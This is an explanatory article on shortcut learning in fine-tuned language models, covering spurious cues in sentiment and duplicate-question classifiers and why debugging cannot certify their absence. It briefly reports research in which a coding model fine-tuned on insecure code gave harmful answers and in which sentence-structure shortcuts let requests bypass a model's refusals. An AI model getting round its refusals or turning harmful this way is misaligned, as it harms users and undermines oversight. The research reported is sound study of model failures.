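# Shortcut learning in fine-tuned language models, and why debugging cannot show that no shortcut remains

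## What a shortcut is and how fine-tuning produces one

Shortcut learning is a trained model's tendency to reach right answers by relying on a cue that happens to accompany them in the training data, instead of doing the task its developers intended. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a sentiment classifier, a model that labels a text as positive or negative. A film reviewer calls Spielberg "a great spinner of a yarn" but adds that this time the director disappointed. The classifier labels the review positive. Wang and colleagues trace the error to the name "Spielberg", which appeared mostly in positive reviews in the training data.

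A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the text and the label that holds in the data but is not part of the task. A shortcut is a decision rule in a model that relies on a spurious correlation and fails when that correlation no longer holds. Reliance is how much a feature causes a model's output to change, not how strongly the feature correlates with labels in the data.

Researchers often compare shortcut learning to Clever Hans, a horse that performed across Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out answers to arithmetic questions with a hoof. A commission of thirteen examined Hans in 1904 and found no trickery. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was watching for involuntary changes in the questioner's posture. Hans got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

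### What fine-tuning minimises

A language model first trains on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on labelled examples of one task, such as reviews marked positive or negative. For each example the model gives every label a probability, and a loss function turns the probability of the correct label into an error score. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to lower the average score. With N examples, texts x and labels y, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

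(1/N) · Σ loss(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

where f_θ(x_i) is the model's output for the i-th text. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation.

The formula includes texts, labels and outputs, but not how the model gets from a text to an output. Two rules that give the same outputs on the training examples therefore have the same average loss, even if their outputs differ widely on other texts. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly. Developers have only limited control over which of these functions the procedure finds.

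The same holds for each small update. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, argue that the updates cannot separate what made the task learnable from what only accompanied it. Their cases come from models that generate text. One coding model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after it was fine-tuned on insecure code. They argue that every training example carried both the task and the persona of a malicious programmer, and that the model learned both.

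### An invented example with 100 reviews

A hypothetical training set has 100 film reviews. Fifty mention a fictional director, Ana Marsh, and 47 of those are positive. The other fifty do not mention her, and 48 of those are negative. A rule that uses only her name (positive if it appears, negative if not) labels 95 of the 100 reviews correctly.

A second rule classifies each review by the opinion the reviewer expresses. It is right on all 90 reviews that state their opinion plainly and on six of the ten that are hedged or ironic, for a total of 96.

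Suppose each rule gives its predicted label a probability equal to the rule's accuracy, and the loss is the usual one, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The average loss per review is then 0.69 for a coin flip, 0.20 for the name rule and 0.17 for the opinion rule. Learning one name therefore reduces the loss by about 94% as much as learning to read opinions would. If the name happens to be right on all ten hedged reviews, the two rules disagree on nine reviews. The opinion rule is right on five of those and the name rule on four, so the intended rule gets only one more training review right.

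A model can also combine the two, using the opinion when it is plain and the name when the opinion is hedged. This mixed rule gets all 100 right, so it scores better on the training objective than the rule the developers wanted. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that in a much simpler class of models, learning a spurious correlation can likewise improve performance on data from the same source as the training data.

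Suppose we now collect 100 new reviews after Marsh has made some bad films, so that her name predicts the right label for only half of them. Ten reviews are again hedged, five in each half, and the opinion rule makes two errors in each half. The last column gives the group gap, which is accuracy on the half where the shortcut is right minus accuracy on the half where it is wrong.

| Rule | Right on the 100 training reviews | Right on the 100 new reviews | Group gap on the new reviews |
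|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 95 | 50 | 100 points |
| Opinion only | 96 | 96 | 0 points |
| Opinion, with the name where the opinion is hedged | 100 | 95 | 10 points |

The new set exposes the name rule at once, but the mixed rule is much harder to catch. Overall, it labels just one fewer review correctly than the opinion rule, but it mislabels every hedged review in which the name suggests the wrong label. A tester who tried only plainly worded reviews would find nothing wrong with it.

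Fine-tuning does produce such rules in practice. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on the filtered reviews. It scored 95.7% on test reviews with the same pattern, but 53.3%, close to guessing, on reviews that contained those words without the pattern. The same model fine-tuned on unfiltered reviews scored 95.6% on the reviews without the pattern.

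Chew and colleagues also looked at which words the model represented as similar. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music"; afterwards they included "disappointing" and "fooled". Fine-tuning had made the model represent a neutral noun much like a negative word. In the filtered data, the cue matched the label every time, a stronger correlation than in most real data, but the same shift appeared in weaker form when the cue matched the label 80% or 90% of the time.

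The few training examples that contradict a shortcut are largely what keep a model from relying on it. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, studied this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Pairs that share many words tend to be labelled "follows", but Tu and colleagues counted 727 among the 393,000 training pairs that broke this pattern completely. When they removed the pairs that most strongly contradicted the pattern, accuracy fell towards chance on a test designed to penalise reliance on word overlap. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect. Accuracy on the ordinary test levelled off after about three passes through the data, but kept rising on the word-overlap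 test until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when the ordinary score stops improving may therefore stop before the model has learned from the exceptions.

### Why an in-distribution test hides the problem

Developers usually split one collection of examples at random, train on one part and test on the other. This is an in-distribution test, because its examples come from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test uses examples from a different source. A random split leaves the collection's accidental patterns in both parts, so a rule that exploits one of them still passes the test. On 1,000 new reviews from the original source, the name rule would get about 950 right and the opinion rule about 960, but that difference would vary by chance with a standard deviation of nearly 10 reviews. In practice the developer has only one model and one score, and a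 score of 95% could come from either rule.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) shows that models with similar test scores can generalize very differently. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, 100 times on MNLI, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the in-distribution test. They were then tested on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

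In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as real use. They start with all possible decision rules and narrow the set. Only some rules fit the training data, fewer also pass an in-distribution test, and fewer still work on data that differ systematically from the training set. A shortcut passes the in-distribution test but fails on the different data, while the intended solution works on both.

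Geirhos and colleagues give the toy case of a network that tells stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when position varied. Shape and position were both valid solutions under the training setup, as three of them write in The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Under their definition, a shortcut can be detected only by a test in which the correlation no longer holds, and the tester has to think of that test.

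Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, survey the evidence for fine-tuned language models, mostly those with fewer than a billion parameters. They distinguish robust features, which keep their value when the data change, from non-robust ones, which help only on data like the training set. The non-robust features they describe include:

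- single words, such as a negation that triggers the label "contradiction";
- overlap between two texts;
- the position of the answer in a passage;
- writing style.

Du and colleagues trace shortcuts to the data, the model and the training process. Crowd workers asked to write a sentence that follows from another tended to delete words from the original, so the two sentences overlapped heavily. Larger models generalised better than smaller ones of the same design, and models tended to learn simple features early in training. Du and colleagues also warn that cleaning a dataset removes only the biases that people have recognised.

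Models newer than those in that survey also learn shortcuts. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three instruction-following models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and measured group gaps on four ordinary datasets. In a fifth, artificial setting, a marker identified every negative review, and after fine-tuning one model relied on little else. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that large language models associate sentence structure with subject area, and that this association can let a request bypass a model's refusals. For GPT-4o and Llama 4, the paper describes this explanation as speculative because their training data could not be confirmed.

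### Correlation, reliance and error

People often confuse three questions about shortcuts that require different evidence: whether a correlation is in the data, whether the model relies on it, and whether that reliance causes errors when the model is used.

Counting answers the question about the data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, treat an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label if the label's probability changes when the attribute is present. That definition is easy to check, but it also takes in the word "excellent" in a positive review. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a broad survey, instead requires that the attribute be non-predictive of the label, which nobody can read off the training set alone. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that counting can mislead in both directions: a feature can correlate with the label although changing it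 would leave the label alone, and a feature that does affect the label can show no correlation. Eisenstein concludes that picking out the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the task. (Some researchers go further and regard every single-word correlation as spurious.)

Researchers also disagree about what "spurious" should mean. Bell and Wang found four reasons in the machine-learning literature for calling a correlation spurious: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise, a human would not use it, or it does social harm. These criteria can conflict. If Ana Marsh made only good films for the rest of her career, her name would still predict a reviewer's opinion well, even though it would remain irrelevant to that opinion.

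Showing that a model relies on a feature takes an experiment on the model. The standard tool is a counterfactual edit, a small change to a text that removes or alters one feature while the rest keeps its meaning. In the Spielberg review, the word "great" might also have pushed the classifier towards "positive", so the wrong label alone does not show that the name was responsible. Replacing the name and running the model again would help to separate the effects of the two words. Ravuru and Srivastava measure how far such edits shift the probability of the associated label, averaged over many texts. Of ten correlated features in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. Neither model relied on one pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though it raised the odds of its associated label tenfold.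 For sentiment, they tested five correlated features in one dataset and eight in another, using a single BERT run on each, and found that the model relied on none of them.

Whether relying on a feature causes errors depends on the feature and on how often the correlation breaks in use. The name rule is wrong on 5% of reviews from the original source and on half of the new ones. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates irrelevant features, such as a director's name, from necessary ones, such as "not". A good model should ignore the name but has to use "not", which is a mistake only if the model ignores the words around it. The damage from relying on a necessary feature is hard to measure, because a test that keeps "not" and changes the right answer must also change other words. In the paper's experiments, a large RoBERTa model scored 56.2%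 on one set of high-overlap pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first, and 93.6% on another. The set with the lower score had grammatical constructions that are rare in MNLI, so some of the failure may have had a cause other than overlap.

### Debugging terms and recurring datasets

In a debugging loop, developers repeatedly find inputs on which a model fails, fine-tune it on corrected examples and test it again. They may organise the work by test topic, a group of test inputs that share one expected behaviour, such as handling negation. A residual shortcut is one that remains in the model after debugging, whether or not anyone knows of it. The mixed rule in the Marsh example would be a residual shortcut if no test topic covered hedged reviews. Certifying that no shortcut remains means proving it or establishing it with a stated statistical bound, either of which is stronger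 than failing to find a counterexample. To score a search tool, researchers often use a planted shortcut, a cue they insert into the training data so that they know what the model has learned.

Four datasets recur in this work:

- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, holds sentences from film reviews; its two-label version, SST-2, has about 67,000 training examples.
- IMDb holds longer film reviews, labelled positive or negative.
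- QQP, or Quora Question Pairs, holds pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled duplicate or not, with about 364,000 pairs for training.
- PAWS holds reworded pairs with high word overlap, many of which differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" exchanged.

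## Shortcuts in sentiment classifiers

Sentiment classifiers have learned shortcuts based on cues ranging from a single name to the writing style of a whole review. Developers can find some of these shortcuts by checking which words a model weights most heavily, but others do not depend on any particular word.

### Names and single words

Film-review classifiers relied on names before fine-tuned language models came into wide use. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) describes a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. After training on film reviews, it relied heavily on words specific to those reviews, including actors' names.

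Wang and colleagues give a second example alongside the Spielberg review. A classifier gave a negative label to a sentence praising the New York subway for sparing passengers the traffic. They attribute the error to the phrase "New York Subway", which occurred mostly with negative labels in the training data. To find such words without drawing up a list in advance, they use three steps:

1. **Extract important words.** BERT combines a text into one summary before it assigns a label, and its attention scores give the weight of each word in that summary. Wang and colleagues multiply each score by the probability of the predicted label and average the results over all the texts. They then take the logarithm and subtract λ/log(1 + c), where c is the number of times the word occurs and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, a rare word can score high by accident.
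2. **Compare datasets.** They run the same model on reviews from another source, rescale both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract one from the other. "Great" should matter for films and restaurants alike, but "Spielberg" only for films. The words with the largest differences become suspects.
3. **Swap in related words.** Some suspects are real evidence that belongs to one subject, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews. Wang and colleagues therefore replace each suspect with near-synonyms and drop it from the list if accuracy hardly changes. In one Amazon review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive.

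Three annotators then judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sample sentences containing it. The table gives the share of the top 50 words they confirmed as shortcuts.

| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp (mostly restaurants) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon Kitchen | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect score for kitchen reviews is probably due largely to the use of electronics reviews as the comparison dataset. Brands such as Pyrex and Cuisinart matter in kitchen reviews but hardly occur in electronics reviews. For film reviews, two thirds of the final list were false alarms. Neither "Spielberg" nor "New York Subway" is among the top shortcuts the paper prints for any dataset.

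Precision is the share of flagged words that are shortcuts, but a developer also needs to know how many shortcuts the method missed. Wang and colleagues could measure that only on a different task, distinguishing surgeons from physicians by their biographies, where earlier researchers had listed twelve gendered words that a good model should ignore. The method's top 50 words included nine of the twelve. The method also cannot detect a shortcut that works equally well in both datasets, because the word's scores cancel in the second step and the method treats it as real evidence.

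Removing the confirmed shortcuts helped only a little. Wang and colleagues masked them during training and testing, then tested each model on a different kind of review. A model trained on kitchen reviews improved from 71.5% to 72.8% accuracy on film reviews, the largest gain of the six transfers. Three others gained between 0.3 and 1.0 points, one did not change, and accuracy fell from 84.3% to 83.7% in the transfer from films to electronics. Either these words caused few of the errors on new data, or the models learned other cues to replace them, and the accuracies alone do not show which.

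The first step also depends on how one measures a word's importance. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) compared four common measures on a film-review classifier. In one review, one measure ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, another ranked it as the least important, and the other two ranked it in between. A developer looking for name shortcuts could flag or clear "eastwood" depending on which measure they used.

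### Ratings written in the review

Many reviews end with a score such as "7 out of 10". Dataset builders often take labels from reviewers' scores, so a score left in the text reveals the label. *Thumbs up?*, an early paper on classifying film reviews, describes automatically converting reviewers' ratings into labels. *Seeing stars* describes removing explicit ratings from the text before use. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2022) reports that at least 12% of the reviews in IMDb still contain numeric ratings.

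Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, showed that a fine-tuned model relied on numerical ratings written in reviews. Their classifier, a large RoBERTa model, scored 95.9% on IMDb. They trained a second language model to rewrite parts of a review and used it to search for small edits that reversed the classifier's prediction. One review praised a war film's characters, acting and comic moments and ended with "7/10". Changing only this rating, to "4/10", turned the prediction negative.

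To check that this was not an isolated case, Ross and colleagues examined 902 reviews for which the search had found an edit that changed at most about 5% of the words. They identified the words that the edits removed more often than their frequency would predict. For edits that made a prediction negative, the top four were scores ("10/10", "8/10", "7/10" and "9"), and the fifth was "enjoyable".

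Counting individual words would have missed this cue. Ebert and colleagues point out that the digit "3" appears in both positive and negative reviews, so it correlates only weakly with the label. They instead grouped reviews by the words that most influenced a BERT classifier. Of 2,500 reviews that the classifier labeled negative, 245 contained a rating. One group, about 5% of the sample, had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2" as its top terms, and 98% of its reviews contained a rating. But that group held only half of the 245. In most of the other reviews with ratings, at most one digit was among the five most influential words, which suggests that the model used ratings in some reviews but not others.

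A rating is the reviewer's own verdict, so it is less clearly irrelevant than a director's name, but it becomes a problem when it outweighs the rest of the review. Filippova and Ebert write that "7 out of 10" can be enough for a positive prediction even if the rest of the review is rewritten to be negative. A classifier that relies so heavily on ratings may do worse on reviews without them, and an accuracy of 95.9% on IMDb does not show how much worse.

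### Style and subject matter

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tests cues that a search for individual words would probably miss. It illustrates them with beer reviews in which casual writers give high ratings and professional critics, who write formally, give low ones. A model trained on such reviews could predict a low rating for a favourable review because it is written formally.

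Zhou and colleagues ran the experiments on style with other texts: Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars, and GoEmotions, a set of short texts labelled here as neutral, amusement, joy or excitement. They used Llama 2 70B, a large language model, to rewrite each text in a formal or casual style. On Yelp, the chance of a formal version rose by 25 percentage points with each star, from 0% for one star to 100% for five. They fine-tuned models on these texts and tested them twice, once with the same pattern and once with the pattern reversed, so that the one-star reviews were the formal ones.

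When the pattern was reversed, BERT's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 41.5% on Yelp and from 89.1% to 30.2% on GoEmotions. In another version, a language model rewrote the texts in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, and BERT's accuracy fell from 60.4% to 33.3% on Yelp and from 73.7% to 18.7% on GoEmotions.

Rewriting the texts could itself have caused some of these errors. If formal language softens a harsh review, its label may no longer fit, and this would cause the most errors in the reversed test. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that labels may have shifted for middling reviews. In a weaker version of the experiment, they multiplied the chance of a formal text in the training data by 0.6, and BERT's drop on Yelp shrank from 19 points to 4. Because the tests were unchanged, rewriting alone probably explains no more than about 4 of the 19 points. On GoEmotions, the drop was still 13 points.

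Zhou and colleagues used the beer reviews to study a different cue, which was opinion about the wrong aspect of the beer. The task was to predict the rating for palate, or how the beer feels in the mouth. They joined each palate review to an aroma review with the same rating, so that a model could get the answer from the wrong half of the text. When they mismatched the halves in the test, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 69.5%. A cue like this is hard to screen for because the aroma half contains ordinary opinion words such as "incredible", which are real evidence of sentiment about aroma but not about palate.

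### Larger models

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned three larger models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Missed cases and false alarms both lower a label's F1 score, and macro F1 is the average over the labels. Each cell gives the score with the training pattern, then the score with the pattern changed.

| Model | Formal or casual, Yelp | Shakespeare or Hemingway, Yelp | Formal or casual, GoEmotions | Aroma opinion, beer |
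|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.2 / 39.7 | 60.5 / 27.1 | 80.5 / 31.3 | 90.5 / 69.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.8 / 61.8 | 62.6 / 57.2 | 70.7 / 34.8 | 79.7 / 77.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.7 / 41.7 | 55.6 / 42.2 | 75.4 / 39.8 | 78.8 / 69.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.6 / 39.5 | 51.5 / 43.2 | 73.5 / 42.1 | 66.7 / 44.1 |

Every drop is statistically significant except Llama 2 13B's on beer. The larger models usually lost less than BERT, but neither size nor a newer design reliably prevented large drops. The formality shortcut lowered Llama 2 7B's score on Yelp by 3 points and the newer Llama 3 8B's by 25, which was more than BERT lost. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model better at detecting subtle features may also be more susceptible to subtle shortcuts.

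More recent experiments also induce sentiment shortcuts in language models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used restaurant reviews filtered so that every positive one mentioned "ambiance" and no negative one did. A model fine-tuned on 4,038 of these reviews predicted positive sentiment when the word appeared. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used a similar link between ambiance and higher ratings. Its method adds an instruction to the training prompts that states the cue, such as "Reviews about ambiance have higher sentiment than other reviews", to make the model less likely to learn it as a general rule. A developer has to find the cue before writing such an instruction.

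In all these experiments, the researchers created the correlation themselves and made it strong. The results show that larger models can learn sentiment shortcuts, but not how often they learn them from ordinary reviews.

### Reviews rewritten to reverse the opinion

Each test so far targets a cue that somebody had already thought of. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) describes a way to test many cues at once without naming them. Crowd workers received IMDb reviews and instructions to reverse the opinion, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. They replaced adjectives, added qualifiers, put praise in sarcastic quotation marks and changed scores, for example from 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10. They left alone everything they considered irrelevant to the opinion, including names, plot and genre.

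A model that relies on those leftovers should do worse on the rewritten reviews, because they still indicate the old label. Kaushik and colleagues had 1,707 original reviews for training, each with one rewritten version, and 488 pairs for testing. They compared fine-tuned BERT with two older designs: a support vector machine (SVM), which here weighs individual words, and a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network that reads text in both directions.

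| Training reviews | Tested on | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 80.0% | 79.3% | 87.4% |
| Original | Rewritten | 51.0% | 55.7% | 82.2% |
| Rewritten | Original | 58.3% | 62.5% | 80.4% |
| Rewritten | Rewritten | 91.2% | 89.1% | 90.8% |

The SVM trained on the original reviews did no better than guessing on the rewritten ones. It gave some of its largest weights to "horror" (negative) and "romantic" (positive), and even to words that carry no sentiment, such as "will" and "my". BERT's accuracy fell by only 5 points, about 25 of the 488 reviews. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that its earlier training on general text may explain the smaller drop.

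Training BERT on more original reviews only narrowed the gap between its scores on original and rewritten reviews from 5.2 points to 4.9. With 19,000 original reviews, it scored 93.2% on originals and 88.3% on rewritten ones. Adding the 1,707 rewritten reviews to the training data raised its score on rewritten reviews to 93.9% and left its score on originals unchanged.

The rewritten reviews may have caused that improvement by weakening BERT's reliance on leftovers or by teaching it how crowd workers edit. A BERT model trained to tell original reviews from rewritten ones was right 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so editing does leave traces. Testing on reviews that no crowd worker has edited helps separate the two causes.

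### Whether training on rewritten reviews helps elsewhere

Suppose 30 training reviews mention "horror", 20 of them negative and 10 positive. If the editors reverse the opinion in all 30 but keep the word, the original and edited reviews together include 30 negative and 30 positive reviews with "horror", and the word no longer predicts the label. The same happens to every word the editors keep, whether or not anyone suspected it of being a shortcut.

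Training on a mix of original and rewritten reviews also improved accuracy on text from other sites. Kaushik and colleagues compared BERT trained on 3,400 reviews, half of them rewritten, with BERT trained on 3,400 originals. The mixed set raised accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. The older models mostly improved as well, some by much more than BERT. On the original IMDb test, however, BERT was less accurate when trained on the mixed set, scoring 88.5% rather than 90.2%.

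In a follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tested whether people needed to do the editing. Software can also turn positive reviews into negative ones, but BERT trained on human edits did better than BERT trained on automatic ones, by 4.9 to 21.5 points on Amazon and 1.9 to 9.5 points on Yelp. They also replaced parts of the training reviews with random words. Replacing the passages that carried the opinion lowered an SVM's accuracy on Yelp by about 29 points. Replacing the rest lowered its accuracy on IMDb by about 10 points but raised its accuracy on Yelp by 1.5. The rest of the text had evidently helped on IMDb and slightly hurt on Yelp, as one would expect of a shortcut.

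Other studies found a smaller benefit or none. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) reports that training on rewritten data raised BERT's macro F1 on sentiment from 0.83 to 0.85 on data from other sources but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.85 on data from the same source. For natural language inference, the sentence-pair task of MNLI, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that rewritten examples did no better than the same amount of ordinary data and could make models less robust to difficult examples.

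Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how rewriting can backfire. Rewriting stops "horror" from predicting the label, but it does the same to any real evidence that the editor leaves unchanged. If a review calls a film gripping and well acted, and the editor changes only "gripping" to "dull", then "well acted" appears once with each label and looks as irrelevant as the genre.

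In a simplified linear model, Joshi and He prove that training on such incomplete edits can produce larger errors than training without edits. If the spurious cue is as strong as the real evidence, this happens whenever the edited features carry less than about 77% of the real signal. They found the same effect in experiments on language inference. RoBERTa trained on edits that only inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertion edits, compared with 74.9% when trained on ordinary data. On edits that replaced words, it scored 67.8%, compared with 75.2% when trained on ordinary data.

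Joshi and He did not test sentiment, where the edits may have been more varied. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers, and the parts they changed overlapped by only about 25%. This disagreement could help, because one editor may change the kind of evidence that another leaves alone in a different review.

### What makes a sentiment cue spurious

In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. Eisenstein uses this sentence to show two differences between the words. First, some reviewers may dislike pizza, but hardly any would mean "amazing" as an insult. Second, replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

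Joshi and colleagues turn the test of replacing words into two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a feature in a text would change the correct label. The probability of sufficiency, for a given label, is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would change the correct label to the given one. A director's name scores low on both, while "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, because adding it does not make every review negative. They define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. Taken strictly, this definition makes nearly every word spurious to some degree, as they concede, because context can change the effect of almost any word.

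Both probabilities are averages over many texts, and a word list fails on the exceptions. In "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", an example from Joshi and colleagues, the whole opinion depends on a film's title. A list that banned titles would remove the only evidence in that sentence. Conversely, "the amazing thing is that anyone finished watching it" is a criticism, although "amazing" would be on any list of approved words.

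The sentiment a word expresses also depends on what is being reviewed. *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, an early paper on classifying reviews, suggests that good films often contain violence and death, so favourable reviews of them contain unpleasant words. "Horror" names a genre in a film review but is a complaint in a hotel review. The annotators who checked Wang and colleagues' list for film reviews confirmed "recycled" as a shortcut, but a critic who calls a plot recycled is giving an opinion. Masking the word everywhere would remove that opinion along with the accidental correlation. Fine-tuning on corrected examples can similarly overcorrect, as happened with sentences about immigration in the AdaTest experiments.

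Kaushik and colleagues call a feature spurious if changing it would not affect whether the label applies, so they do not need a list of spurious features. This definition allows for context, but someone has to judge each text, and the judgement depends on what the classifier is for. For example, their editors treated a score out of ten as part of the opinion and changed it. *Seeing stars* deleted such scores because its aim was to infer the rating from the rest of the text.

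The sentiment classifiers that Ravuru and Srivastava tested relied on none of the correlated features, so even a perfect list of such features would not show which cues a given model uses.

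## Shortcuts in duplicate-question models

Quora users often post a question that somebody has already asked in other words. A duplicate-question model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* gives the example of "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer question that begins "If I had to choose between learning Java and Python". A good model should label these as duplicates despite their different structure. Of the 404,351 pairs in the Quora Question Pairs (QQP) dataset, 149,306 (37%) are duplicates, according to Packt's *presenting the dataset*.

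A sentiment shortcut depends on a feature of a single text. In duplicate-question detection, a shortcut can also depend on how the two questions resemble each other, or on how the dataset's builders chose which questions to pair.

### Shared words

The non-duplicate pairs in QQP are mainly questions on related topics, and few of these pairs have most of their words in common. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports about 1,000 QQP pairs in which both questions contain exactly the same words in a different order. Only 20% of those are non-duplicates, so a model that answers "duplicate" whenever the words match is right on the other 80%.

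This rule fails on some requests for flights. "Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC", but "Flights from Florida to New York" describes a trip in the opposite direction. One way to measure overlap is to divide the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the shorter text. The first two requests share four words out of five, an overlap of 80%. The first and third share all six, an overlap of 100%. A model that relies on overlap would be more confident that the first and third requests are duplicates than that the first and second are.

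QQP has too few pairs like the first and third requests to test for this, so Zhang, Baldridge and He made more of them in three steps:

1. **Swap words.** Software tags each word or phrase by type, such as adjective or place name, and refills each position with an item of the same type from the same question. "New York" and "Florida" are both place names, so they can trade places. A language model picks the most natural result, and the software keeps it only if it is nearly as probable as the original. About 3% of candidates get through.
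2. **Correct the grammar.** Annotators see each new question without its source and accept, fix or reject it. They kept 14,325 of the 16,280 Quora questions.
3. **Judge the meaning.** Five annotators decide whether the new question means the same as the original. A pair stays in the main dataset if at least four of them agree.

The Quora part of PAWS has 11,988 pairs for training and 677 for testing. About 31% are duplicates, because some word swaps don't change the meaning, as when "study or job" becomes "job or study". A larger part uses sentences from Wikipedia. It also includes sentences translated into German and back, which are mostly paraphrases and make the labels more balanced.

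### Scores on PAWS

Zhang, Baldridge and He trained six models on QQP and tested them on the Quora part of PAWS. They then repeated the training with the PAWS training pairs added. The table shows accuracy for three of the models.

| Model | QQP test | PAWS, trained on QQP | PAWS, trained on QQP and PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words and two-word sequences | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Bi-LSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
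| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

An accuracy of 33.5% is far below the 50% that guessing would give. A model that always answered "duplicate" would score about 31%, so BERT was giving that answer almost every time. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports nearly the same drop for BERT, from 91.3% on QQP to 32.2% on PAWS.

Adding the PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS by more than 51 points and left its QQP score unchanged at 90.5%. The QQP test therefore could not distinguish a model that relied heavily on word overlap from one that had largely stopped doing so. The simplest model gained only one point on PAWS because it can barely represent word order.

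In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) tested whether larger models and more training would solve the problem without new data. They trained only on QQP and measured the group gap on PAWS. The table compares small models after one pass through the training data with large models after six.

| Model | QQP score | PAWS, overlap gives the right answer | PAWS, overlap gives the wrong answer | Group gap |
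|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base, one pass | 89.4% | 93.7% | 9.3% | 84.4 points |
| RoBERTa large, six passes | 91.9% | 94.8% | 23.9% | 70.9 points |
| ELECTRA base, one pass | 90.0% | 89.3% | 17.5% | 71.8 points |
| ELECTRA large, six passes | 92.5% | 93.7% | 42.0% | 51.7 points |

The gaps shrank but stayed large, and size did not always help. After six passes, the small RoBERTa had a slightly smaller gap (68.2 points) than the large one. On a word-overlap test for MNLI, the same large RoBERTa design had a gap of only 4.2 points after six passes. A result on one task's overlap shortcut therefore says little about another's. (Sun and Troitskii have since reduced group gaps in newer models without retraining them, by a method that a later section describes.)

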